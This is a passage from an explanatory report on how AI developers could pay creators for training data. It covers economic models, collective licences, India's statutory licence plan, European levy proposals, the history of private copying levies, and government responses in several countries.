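| Customers buying from L | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers buying from H | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers using the AI | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| L's profit | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| H's profit | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' gain | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
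| Total | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

The customers' gain, or consumer surplus, is the difference between what the pictures are worth to them and what they pay. Payment for data almost eliminates it, because AI customers pay exactly what the picture is worth to them and H's remaining customers pay much more than before. The total surplus, which is everybody's gains added together, rises by about 5%, because most of the customers who switch to the AI value its picture more than the one they would have bought from a creator. About two thirds of the rise comes from H's former customers and the rest from L's, and L is far better off despite losing every customer.

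In this example the platform earns $4,000 less if it pays creators for their data, so it would not do so voluntarily. It may prefer to pay when creators' costs of staying are higher, because keeping them through sales becomes expensive. As the AI improves, a platform that pays moves more and more customers to the AI. Once the AI matches H's quality, H has no customers either, and both creators earn money only from their data.

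How far this applies outside such platforms depends mainly on whether creators can threaten to leave. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the result weakens if the platform has permanent rights to old pictures. A company that has already copied the open web has no need to protect anyone's sales, so it will displace creators whether or not it pays them, and paying them mainly transfers money from the company to them. The model also has only two creators, each of whom matters a great deal to the AI. A platform with a million creators would not lower its prices to keep one of them. The equal split is also generous to L. If the platform paid by contribution and her pictures did little to improve the AI, her share might not cover her costs. If customers had trouble getting the picture they wanted from the AI, L would get some of her sales back.

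### Free use, ownership and a set price

Luo and colleagues treat the quality of creators' work as fixed. Farboodi and colleagues ask how much effort creators will make when their only buyer is an AI company that combines all their work. If the company can use the work without paying, nobody in their model makes any effort. This exaggerates the effect, because creators in the model cannot sell directly to the public, and real people also write for readers, reputation or pleasure.

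Farboodi and colleagues find that even with strong property rights, where every creator owns her work and deals cost nothing to make, the quality of the AI's output is exactly half of what would be best for society. A single buyer sets the price, and because works overlap, each creator who sells also sells part of what the others could have offered. The more the works resemble each other, the lower the price. The shortfall in effort is greatest among original creators, who would ideally put in a great deal but put in only about half of that. Producers of common work put in nearly as much as they should, which is little. Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and moves some of the money from common work to original work. They also expect AI models to deteriorate as original creators drop out, but they have not yet proved this.

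Even so, half the best level is far better than none, so in their model ownership fails less badly than free use.

Peukert uses a simulation of creators, AI companies and AI users to compare four policies. He separates existing works from new ones. Paying for a photograph taken in 2015 cannot cause anyone to take it, so he thinks copyright payments are useful only if they lead to new work. He cites studies of stock-photo sites in which new uploads fell by about a fifth after the sites allowed AI training on their pictures or began to accept AI-made ones.

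| Policy | What AI companies may use | Total gain to society per year |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Everything, for a set royalty | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Works whose owners agree to a price | $84.6 billion |
| Free use | Everything, without payment | $79.8 billion |
| Free use unless the owner objects | Everything except the works of those who object | $73.9 billion |

The lowest-ranked policy resembles the European Union's current rule for commercial developers. It removes some works from training but doesn't pay anyone to make new ones.

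The statutory licence ranks first partly because it gives creators so little. Their $2.2 billion in royalties only just covers the cost of the extra works, leaving them $3 million of net income, compared with $32.2 billion in the licensing market. The advantage of the statutory licence goes mostly to people who use AI, who gain $96.7 billion under it and $54.9 billion in the licensing market. A ranking by total gain counts a dollar saved by a chatbot's customer the same as a dollar earned by an illustrator, so someone who cares mainly about creators' incomes could accept all the simulation's results and still choose the licensing market.

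Farboodi and colleagues expect a market to pay creators too little, while Peukert expects it to pay them so much that prices rise and users go without. They differ because Farboodi and colleagues let one AI company set the price, while Peukert gives creators half the bargaining power. For individual creators, the first assumption is closer to what has happened so far, given payments of less than a cent per picture and known licence fees of about $360 million a year. Peukert presents his figures as illustrations of how the model works, not as policy advice. In his statutory-licence simulation, AI companies earn only $2.3 billion, far less than the $108 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic now take in. The ranking also depends on fresh human work remaining valuable to AI. If developers need less of it, a royalty that pays only for new work should shrink towards zero.

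### Workers as suppliers of data

Many employees could end up in L's position in the platform example. The AI takes over what she used to sell, but she keeps an income because it continues to learn from her. A call-centre worker might be in the same position if her recorded calls trained the system that replaced her. If enough people were paid this way, data income could offset part of a fall in the labour share.

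But L has advantages that the call-centre worker lacks. L owns her pictures and can take them away, while an employer usually controls its call recordings and can keep them when the worker leaves. Only one other creator could replace any of L's data, but thousands of colleagues have had nearly the same conversations as the worker. If the worker bargained alone, she would be like the owner who gets $2.90. Her old calls would also lose value as products and customers' questions changed, and she would produce no new ones after losing her job.

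Even with all her advantages, L gets her $7,100 only because somebody requires the platform to pay. A displaced worker would need a law, a union agreement or a contract signed before her calls were recorded. Without one, the company can train the system on those calls, end her job and owe her nothing for the data.

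## How would collective licences and levies pay creators?

Nobody will negotiate over a picture worth less than a cent, so most proposals for paying creators replace millions of separate deals with one large payment from AI companies to a single body, which divides the money. The proposals differ most in how much they depend on copyright owners' consent. A voluntary collective licence covers only owners who join, an extended collective licence covers owners unless they opt out, and a statutory licence covers owners whether or not they consent. A levy need not involve consent at all, since the state can charge AI companies for selling a product and give the money to people who own no copyright.

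| Design | Who may refuse | Who sets the price | Basis of the charge | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Any owner, by not joining | The society and the AI company | Whatever they agree | The society's members |
| Extended collective licence | Any owner, by leaving | The society and the AI company | Whatever they agree | Members, and non-members the society can find |
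| Statutory licence | No owner | A public body or a court | Usually revenue, or a fixed sum per use | Rightsholders, through a society |
| Levy | No owner, unless the law adds a right to object | The legislature, or a body it appoints | Revenue, or the price of a device | Anyone the law names |

### Licences that owners can leave

Voluntary licences need no new law, and collecting societies have begun to offer them for AI training. STIM, the Swedish music society, announced one in September 2025, and societies in the United States and Britain have announced others. According to *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, such licences are still rare in the European Union, while AI developers signed more than 79 deals with single owners worldwide in the two years to February 2025. The creators most at risk from AI often have no time to join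 a society or have never heard of the licence. A society that represents only some of the works also has little leverage, as in the earlier bargaining example.

Lawmakers can close that gap with an extended collective licence. Nordic countries introduced these in the 1960s so that broadcasters could use music and literature without tracking down every author. A society that already represents many of the owners in its field negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to the field's other owners. The European Broadcasting Union, whose member broadcasters rely on such licences, thinks a society should treat members and non-members equally, let anyone leave at any time, search for missing owners, and keep their money for several years in case they turn up.

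Owners who can get better terms elsewhere have the most reason to leave a collective licence. If the big newspapers and record labels go, AI companies can more easily do without the remaining works, and the price falls for everyone who stays. Some creators would leave on principle. Spain's government drafted an extended licence for AI training in late 2024, but creators protested and it withdrew the draft within months. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), a post on an Indian intellectual-property blog, cites an informal Spanish survey in which authors said they would rather not license their works to AI developers at all.

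A committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) considered extended licences in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper. It feared that a society controlling all the works in its field would demand too much, and that this would hurt start-ups more than the largest developers, who can afford to pay. The concern in Wolters Kluwer's post is the opposite, that societies are too weak against companies that can deal directly with the owners of big catalogues.

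Which worry is justified probably depends on whether the law allows unlicensed training. A developer that can rely on fair use or a text-and-data-mining exception will not pay much for a licence. If training without a licence is illegal, a collecting society that covers nearly all the works can ask a high price. An extended collective licence therefore does little for creators in a country whose courts have ruled the copying lawful.

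### India's plan for a licence that nobody can refuse

Most technology companies that the Indian committee heard from wanted a free exception for AI training, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences. The committee's majority chose a statutory licence instead, partly because a developer would otherwise have to approach a huge number of copyright owners, potentially a billion according to DPIIT's paper. The majority also noted that developers could ignore a voluntary scheme and use ready-made collections into which third parties had already copied much of the internet. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented, while the country's IT ministry supported the plan.

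A developer could train on any work it had lawfully accessed, and the owner could not object. LiveLaw reports in *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025) that the developer still could not bypass a paywall. It would owe nothing until it earned money from its AI system, and would then pay a fixed percentage of its gross global revenue from the system, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), a summary by the EU advice service IP Helpdesk. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage, subject to court review. LatestLY, an Indian news site, adds that the committee would include experts and representatives of rightsholders and the AI industry, and would revisit the rate every three years.

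Suppose the rate is 2% and a developer earns $1 billion a year worldwide. It pays $20 million to the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, a new non-profit body that would have one member society for each class of works. It also files a summary of the kinds and sources of its training data, which the Collective uses to divide the money between the classes. If music gets a tenth, the music society receives $2 million, deducts its costs and pays the owners who have registered their songs, whether or not they are members of the society.

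Dividing the pool between classes of work may be harder than collecting it. Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar whom the committee cites, pointed out in 2024 that earlier collective schemes each covered one industry, whereas one AI model may learn from books, photographs, songs and films. She concluded that a universal licence was not feasible because the inputs differ so much in value. A minute of video takes far more storage than a novel, so dividing the money by volume would give film companies most of it, while dividing it by number of works would favour photographers and people who post on forums. The Indian plan spares developers from dealing with many societies, but the societies would still have to agree on their shares. DPIIT's paper lists only four registered copyright societies in India, which cover sound recordings, films, songs and screenplays but not books, newspapers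 or photographs.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, raised another problem in its *Response to Working Paper* (2026). If payment depends on the number of registered works, people will register junk. Someone with a chatbot could write 10,000 poems in an afternoon and claim 10,000 shares. A society can guard against this by counting readers or sales instead of works. VG Wort, the German society for writers, pays for texts on websites according to how many people visit them, and only if the number of visits reaches a minimum. But the minimum also excludes many honest writers with small audiences.

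CCIA objects even more strongly to charging a percentage of global revenue. It asks why Indian owners should profit from sales in countries where Indian copyright law does not apply and where local creators may have claims of their own. The choice of base matters at least as much as the rate. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year at their latest pace, so 1% of their global revenue would be $1.08 billion. If 5% of their sales were in India, 1% of their Indian revenue would be only $54 million. There is a case for the larger base because a model trained on Indian books earns money everywhere, but other countries could make the same argument. If fifty countries each charged 2% of global revenue, a developer would owe all its revenue. CCIA also warns that developers might leave Indian material out of their training data to avoid the charge, which would give Indian users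 worse models.

Copyright owners might not receive much of the money. The Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), a response from an Indian think tank, points to a labour welfare fund that holds 52 billion rupees (more than half a billion dollars) that the authorities collected but did not pay out. Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, expects only the big record labels and publishers to gain, because individual artists would have no bargaining power inside the scheme.

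A statutory licence normally permits something that would otherwise be illegal, such as a radio station playing a song without the copyright owner's permission. Scaria also argues that if training doesn't infringe copyright, there is nothing to license, and the payment is really a tax on AI developers. He would rather call it a tax and share the proceeds more widely.

In July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court strengthened this objection by refusing to stop OpenAI from using articles by ANI, an Indian news agency, while the agency's lawsuit continues. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports his preliminary view that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. He also thought that nobody could develop a language model economically if they needed licences from many sources. A blanket licence from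 one source would remove that difficulty, so his reasoning does not rule out the committee's plan. A parliament can also require payment for lawful copying, as European countries have done with home taping.

India's plan has stalled for now. The government extended its consultation to 6 February 2026 (Storyboard18, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights* quoted an official who expected a second paper, on works made with AI, within about two months of the first. The second paper had still not appeared when Hindustan Times published *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* on 4 October 2026. India's plan is the most detailed that any government has published, but the country has neither a bill nor a royalty rate.

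### What owners lose when they cannot refuse

The right to refuse is worth a lot to some owners and almost nothing to others. News Corp could sell its archive to OpenAI for about $50 million a year because it controlled access to its articles. Under India's plan, a developer with a lawful subscription could train on those articles and pay the official rate. CCIA, whose members would have to pay, argues that the plan would cap what publishers can earn. An illustrator whose portfolio is on the open web would lose much less. She has a right to refuse but cannot tell whether AI companies respect it, and most of them now pay her nothing. So a statutory licence moves money from owners who can bargain to those who cannot, provided that the collecting society pays them.

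No payment can compensate authors who object to AI as such. A poet, for example, might not want her work to help a machine write advertising. Collective licences and levies can offer her only money, so they treat her objection as a demand for payment.

International law may also limit how far a country can go. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, allows copying without permission only if it passes a three-step test: the copying must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, a licence covering almost any work may not count as a special case, but laws on private copying are just as broad and have survived. A licence limited to the copying done in training is less likely to conflict with normal exploitation, since one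 book among millions would earn very little from training anyway. The usual complaint about these schemes is that the payments are small, but small payments also support the case that the schemes are legal.

Fair payment can also reduce the harm to authors, but giving them no way to refuse may still go too far. A licence limited to training would not cover a chatbot that recites song lyrics, as the Munich court found OpenAI's models could, so the developer would need permission for that as well. A licence narrow enough to be legally safe may therefore offer developers too little for them to support it.

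### Mistral's levy and Open Future's fund

On 20 March 2026 Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, proposed a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, to reflect their use of publicly available online content. In his *Financial Times* article, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, he argued that American and Chinese developers train at home under permissive rules and then sell in Europe, where developers like his face a patchwork of national laws. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) reports that the money would go to a central fund that invests in new content and supports cultural industries.

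Tech.eu gives the rate as 1% to 5%, which Mistral did not confirm, while European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives it as about 1% to 1.5%. In return, developers would get a legal right to train on anything freely accessible online. Mistral would ask for a levy on itself because it would get legal certainty, while its American competitors, which sell far more in Europe, would pay most of the levy. Creators would lose the right to refuse and the chance to negotiate, and those whose past works had trained the models would have no particular claim on the fund.

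Open Future, a European think tank that promotes openly shared knowledge, published a more detailed scheme on 10 November 2026 after consulting Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Its *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) is a discussion paper for a European Commission consultation and contains no draft law.

Anyone who commercially supplies access on the EU market to an AI model trained on publicly available content would owe the payment, regardless of where they have their headquarters or trained the model. Training abroad would therefore not protect a developer the way it did in Getty's case in London. Researchers would pay nothing, nor would a developer that releases a model under an open-source licence, but a company that sold access to such a model would have to pay.

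Companies would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from model access into a single fund. In exchange, copyright owners could no longer reserve their rights over publicly available content, as the EU's text-and-data-mining exception now lets them do. They could still keep a work outside the scheme by putting it behind a paywall or other access control, and developers would then have to negotiate for it. Newspapers could also keep selling deals that let a chatbot look up current articles to answer a question, because the scheme would not affect them.

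The fund would pay most of its money to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Creators could not waive their claim to payment, so a publisher could not make an author sign it away. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects such as Wikipedia. Many of these own little copyright in the material they look after, but AI developers benefit from their work. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) had criticised the Indian plan for paying only rightsholders.

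Under Open Future's scheme, creators can still withhold their work from AI by not publishing it openly. This works well for a newspaper with subscribers but badly for a photographer who needs strangers to see her pictures. A novelist whose books are only for sale may not be covered by the fund and would have to rely on licences or lawsuits. The scheme therefore mainly helps people who publish on the open web, who currently have the least bargaining power.

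Open Future has not settled the rate, the size of the shares, how to treat open models, or how to count "deemed" access to a model, which presumably arises when a company builds a model into its own search engine or office software instead of selling access to it. The way deemed access is counted could determine how much the fund raises, because if only separate sales of access counted, companies would have a reason to give the model away and earn their money from the product around it.

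Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested a higher rate, an interim flat fee of 5% to 7% of global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* criticised him for not specifying whose revenue he meant or from which activities.

### Sixty years of levies on private copying

Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, compares Mensch's idea to private copying levies, which are charges on products that people use to copy works at home, such as blank discs and phones. The levies began in West Germany, where the music society GEMA wanted payment when people taped songs on the new home recorders. The courts agreed that taping needed permission. But in 1964 the Federal Court of Justice refused to let GEMA collect the names of people who bought recorders, because enforcing its rights would have meant intruding into their homes. So the 1965 copyright act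 allowed home taping and made manufacturers pay up to 5% of a recorder's price. Copyright owners could not police home taping, and they have the same difficulty with AI training.

Most EU countries followed. France now collects roughly €250 million to €300 million a year from its levy, or about €4 per inhabitant. Its law reserves a quarter of this for cultural events, training artists and similar purposes. Of the rest, the money for sound recordings goes half to authors, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers, and the money for films is split equally among the three groups. A French singer therefore gets her share even if her record company owns the recording.

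The law was less clear about the shares in Belgium and Germany, and courts in both disputes ruled against publishers. Belgium gave publishers half of its copying levy for printed works. In 2015, in a dispute over the levy between the printer company Hewlett-Packard and the Belgian collecting society Reprobel, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishers could not take compensation owed to authors for the copying. The following year Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort should not have been giving publishers a fixed share, and publishers had to pay back large sums. They then lobbied for a change, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive allowed countries to give them a share again. The German law that followed gives the author at least two thirds unless the society's rules provide otherwise.

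Publishers thus recovered through legislation part of what they had lost in court, which suggests that a guaranteed share for authors needs to be written into any AI levy from the start and defended afterwards. The 2019 change also shows that authors can receive most of the money if the law specifies it, whereas Anthropic's settlement gave them only half by default.

Sellers of the taxed products have disputed which sales the levy covers. In 2010 Padawan, a Spanish shop that sold blank discs, persuaded the Court of Justice that a country could not charge the levy indiscriminately on discs and devices bought by businesses for other purposes. Spain abolished its levy the next year and paid creators from the state budget instead, cutting the total from about €115 million a year to about €5 million. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled against the budget scheme because it charged taxpayers in general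 rather than the people who made copies, and Spain brought the levy back in 2017. Creators recovered their income only because EU law entitled them to fair compensation, a protection that a fund dependent on the annual budget would not have had.

The American levy failed for a different reason. A 1992 law charged 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on the blank media for them. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it copied music from a computer's hard drive, and hard drives hold much besides music. Listeners moved to computers and portable players, and the levy never raised more than a few million dollars a year. Europe's levies survived the same change because governments kept extending them to new devices, including phones and tablets.

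The history of private copying levies supports part of the precedent reading, since these compulsory payments to creators have lasted sixty years despite determined opposition. But they have stayed within copyright and the arts. No country has used them as a model for paying people who lost their jobs when offices bought computers. An AI levy might spread further, because more people would see their own work in the product, but this history gives no reason to expect it.

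### What a levy would pay each person

The payment per person depends on four uncertain numbers. If a fifth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $108 billion a year comes from the EU, the base is $21.6 billion. This example assumes that the fund sets aside 20% for libraries, archives and public media, and that authors and performers get two thirds of the rest, as German authors do by default. It also assumes that two million of them claim equal shares, which is slightly more people than the number of artists and writers that EU statisticians count.

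| | Levy of 1% | Levy of 1.5% | Levy of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fund | $216 million | $324 million | $1,080 million |
| Libraries, archives and public media | $43 million | $65 million | $216 million |
| Publishers, labels and other owners | $58 million | $86 million | $288 million |
| Authors and performers | $115 million | $173 million | $576 million |
| Each author or performer | $58 | $86 | $288 |

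At 1%, an author would have to collect $58 a year for 27 years to match her default share of the Anthropic settlement for one book. The table leaves out the collecting societies' costs, which would lower the payment, and the AI revenue of Google, Microsoft and others, which would raise it. Real funds also do not pay everyone equally. If the fund paid by sales or readership, a few successful authors would get most of the money and the median recipient would get less than $58.

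This is a strong objection to using a levy as income support, but a weaker one to the levy itself. Most people whose work is on the open web have so far received nothing. A 5% levy would raise about $1.1 billion, roughly what AI companies may now be paying for all licences worldwide. Unlike a settlement, a levy also pays more as revenue grows. If the two companies sold ten times as much in Europe, the 1% levy would pay each creator $580 a year.

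Mensch's version avoids the problem by paying only some creators. The same $216 million could fund 10,800 grants of $20,000 for new work, each enough to pay for a good part of a novel or a documentary. This would fit Peukert's recommendation to set payments at the lowest level that keeps creators producing. But a committee would choose who received the grants, and an author whose books were used to train the models could apply and get nothing.

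### Paying for use or paying for losses

In *Consent and Compensation* (2024), law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun propose combining a levy with a right to refuse. Owners who object could require an AI company to remove their works from its databases once they had documented an infringement. Owners who do not object would be paid from a levy on AI companies for the unlicensed use of their works. This addresses the complaint about consent better than the Indian plan does, but to have her work removed, an owner has to know that a company used it, and most developers do not publish lists of their training data.

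The economist Joshua Gans would base payment on creators' losses instead, in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model needs too many works for its developer to negotiate for each one, he would let the training go ahead and later compensate only creators whose losses pass a threshold. An illustrator who lost half her commissions could claim, but a blogger who lost $20 of advertising or a novelist whose sales had not changed could not. Developers would have some reason to avoid products that replace the works used in training, because those products would lead to the largest claims.

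This approach would pay more to creators who are badly hurt. If 20,000 of the two million European creators passed the threshold and shared the $115 million, each would get $5,760 instead of $58. The approach also fits fair use, where the effect on the market for the original already counts heavily.

However, it would be hard to prove the loss and what caused it. The writers who sued Meta brought no evidence of harm to their sales. An image generator trained on an illustrator's pictures also learned from millions of other people's, and would probably have taken her customers even if it had never seen hers. If she must show that copying her own pictures caused the loss, she will almost always fail. A rule that only required her to show that AI took her customers would not depend on her having supplied any training data, so a displaced call-centre worker could make the same claim.

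## How have governments answered creators' demands?

No government compared here has passed a law that makes AI companies pay for training data. Creators' groups have had much more success at stopping proposed laws, mainly ones that would let AI companies train without permission.

| | Main proposal | What happened | Commercial training today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Exception for computer analysis | Parliament passed it in 2021 | Lawful with lawful access, and owners cannot object |
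| European Union | Full disclosure and collective licences (2026) | The Commission was still consulting in November 2026 | Lawful unless the owner objects |
| United Kingdom | Exception unless the owner objects (2024) | The government gave up its preference in March 2026 | Needs permission |
| Australia | Exception (2025), then licences covering everyone who does not opt out (2026) | The government ruled out the first and is still consulting on the second | Needs permission |
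| United States | Bill requiring owners' consent (2025) | Congress has not passed it | Depends on how courts apply fair use |

### Exceptions from before ChatGPT

Japan, the EU and Singapore all passed their copyright exceptions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Singapore's is one of the broadest. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, including for profit. Owners cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the copying has no effect. A Singaporean newspaper can put its articles behind a paywall, but its subscription terms cannot stop a paying developer from training on them.

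Copyright owners in the EU can at least object to AI training on their work, but they have trouble making a valid objection. According to Wolters Kluwer's post, there is no standard format, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what makes an objection valid. In a resolution on 10 March 2026, the European Parliament asked the Commission to make AI companies disclose their training data in full, encourage collective licences in each sector, and have the EU's intellectual property office manage objections.

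The resolution also asked for a presumption of infringement against companies that fail to disclose what they trained on. At present, an author who sues must show that the developer copied her book, although only the developer knows what it trained on. The presumption would require a developer that kept its list secret to prove that it had not infringed her copyright. This would probably help creators more than the rest of the resolution, because it would give developers a reason to fear lawsuits from people who cannot find out what is in a training set.

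Parliament cannot enact any of this by itself, since only the Commission can propose EU legislation. None of these steps would repeal the exception, so a developer that disclosed everything and respected every objection could still train on the remaining works without paying. So far the EU has enacted only a weaker disclosure rule. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a photographer cannot tell from a list of large collections and websites whether her pictures were included.

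### Britain's retreat

In December 2024 the British government asked for views on four options: leaving copyright law unchanged, requiring a licence in every case, a broad exception, and an exception for works whose owners had not objected. It preferred the last option, together with rules on disclosure. British law already let researchers mine texts for non-commercial purposes, and the change would have extended this permission to AI companies.

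In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios in protest, and many newspapers carried a shared protest message on their front pages. Of the people who answered the consultation through the government's online form, 88% wanted licences to be required in every case and only 3% chose the government's preferred option. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to amend a bill on data use so that AI developers would have to disclose their training data. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendment each time. The Lords had to settle for a requirement that the government publish a report on copyright and AI.

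That report came out on 18 March 2026, and the government no longer backed any of the options. It announced a review of how creators can control their works online, including technical standards and good practice on disclosure. Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, asked instead for a legal duty to disclose. It passed 10,000 signatures in August 2026, enough to require a written reply. The government answered that it was considering the idea and would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes would work for the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy.

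Few proposals could meet that condition, so it favours the existing law. British creators keep their right to refuse, but the Getty case showed that this right is of little use against a company that trains its models abroad. The government's retreat has not raised creators' earnings.

### Australia's two changes of direction

Australian copyright law has no exception for AI training. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, proposed one, which the National Law Review compared with exceptions in the EU and Singapore. Media companies and creators fiercely opposed it, and Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out that October. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she left open whether to create a new paid collective licensing system or keep relying on voluntary deals.

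Anthropic told the Australian government that an investment of US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) in AI development and data centres depended on clarity about copyright, according to a Treasury briefing described in The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. The company did not ask for an outright exemption, but it was concerned about the "long tail" of small copyright owners whom it could hardly find or negotiate with. David Pocock, an independent senator, later alleged that ministers were considering a much bigger bargain, in which AI companies would get an exemption in return for at least A$50 billion of data centres and about A$350 million a year for a creators' fund. Ministers said his description was inaccurate.

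If the figure was right, the fund would have been worth about US$240 million a year, or two thirds of all licence fees worldwide whose amounts are known. Creators' groups opposed the idea anyway. A newspaper or record label that gave up its right to refuse might never get it back, and a later government could shrink the fund or the companies could stop paying into it.

In July 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that artists would control whether AI companies used their work and at what price, and added, "Anything less, is theft". Bell (2026), an Australian lawyer, describes planned legislation that would expressly prohibit training on Australian works without authorisation.

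Two months later Pocock tabled confidential government proposals in the Senate. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. Under the first, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian work unless its owner had digitally protected it. The second was a form of extended collective licence. Under either option, a songwriter who did nothing would lose her right to refuse the use of her songs for training.

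The first option would also weaken the owners who were supposed to get deals. If a developer needed agreements with 20 of 100 rights companies to earn the right to train on everything, it could sign with the 20 that asked for the least. Any company that held out for more would risk getting nothing while the developer used its works anyway. Owners would then undercut each other, whereas in the earlier example they earned the most by bargaining jointly.

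The opposition's legal spokeswoman, Michaelia Cash, called the plan an exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Letters of objection followed from abroad. In October the American publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) and 61 other organisations warned that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement", where developers would train models for a small payment and then sell them everywhere. In November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents individual creators and large businesses, argued that a right to payment without a right to refuse has no precedent in AI and would earn creators a tiny fraction of what their work is worth.

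Creators' representatives disagreed about licensing. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, supported an extended licence because it would help smaller owners reach the market. The big publishers and labels wanted voluntary deals, as did AIIA (2025), the Australian technology industry's association, which opposed both statutory and extended licences. A large publisher prefers voluntary deals because it expects to do better alone, while a technology company prefers them because it need not buy anything if it can train in another country. APRA AMCOS, which licenses songwriters' music in Australia and New Zealand, complains that no major AI platform has asked for a licence there in four years.

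On 24 November 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators and rightsholders to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. Bansal (2026) notes in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the committee did not explain how the payment would work. The recommendation also covers only training in Australia, which developers say they avoid because of the copyright law. A Senate committee made a similar recommendation two years earlier, according to Complete Music Update's *"Unprecedented theft" by AI companies of creators work must be tackled* (2024). The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

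Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the November committee also heard evidence that staff often feel managers impose AI on them. The committee recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers earlier. So the same committee wanted penalties to back creators' pay but only encouragement to protect workers. This is a small piece of evidence for the special-case reading, since creators already had a property right that politicians could offer to enforce.

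### Washington leaves it to the courts

In July 2025 President Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. In May he had dismissed the head of the Copyright Office, a day after it released a report questioning whether all commercial training was fair use. She challenged the dismissal in court.

Some members of Congress disagree with him. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2025 that would make AI companies liable if they trained on works without the owners' explicit consent. Other bills would make companies disclose their training data. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

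The White House published recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that they affirm that training is fair use, leave the question to the courts, and suggest that Congress explore voluntary licensing. A law on voluntary licensing could still help creators by letting them agree on a joint price, because independent sellers who do so now risk breaking US antitrust law. But it would not oblige any company to buy a licence.

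States have done a little more. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish summaries of the data they trained on. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws that hinder AI, and he wants a single federal standard. Even without that challenge, states would have trouble requiring developers to pay creators, because federal law overrides most state rules that work like copyright.

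### What polls and lobbying records can tell us

Most people seem to sympathise with creators, but pollsters have rarely asked about a specific payment. In February 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 10,133 American adults whether AI programs that generate text and images need to credit the sources they rely on. Of these, 54% said yes, 14% said no, and the rest were unsure. Giving credit costs a company far less than paying. In a poll published a month earlier by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stricter AI rules, about 70% of respondents thought AI companies should compensate news outlets for training on their articles.

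UK Music, which represents the British music industry, commissioned a survey of about 2,000 adults in 2024. Around 80% agreed that the law should stop companies from training AI on an artist's music without the artist's knowledge or permission. But people tend to agree with statements in polls, and this one did not mention any cost, such as a more expensive chatbot. It also referred to the artist's permission, although the artist may have sold the rights to a label. People who agreed might be much less keen on a licence that paid mostly record companies.

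Petitions and campaigns are even weaker evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026) reports more than 7,000 signatures on an open letter. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) describes a November campaign that includes a poll, but people who visit a campaign's website are likely to support it already. Politicians can still see from such numbers how many people care enough to act.

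Nobody can say exactly how much either side spends on lobbying about training data, because companies in the United States must report their total spending on federal lobbying and the issues they raised, but not how much they spent on each. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024 and Meta $24.4 million, and both totals cover many other subjects. Investors and AI executives have also committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund set up in 2025 that opposes strict AI regulation in general. Film studios, record labels and news companies lobby too, and their reports have the same gap, so the figures do not show whether AI companies outspent rightsholders on this issue.

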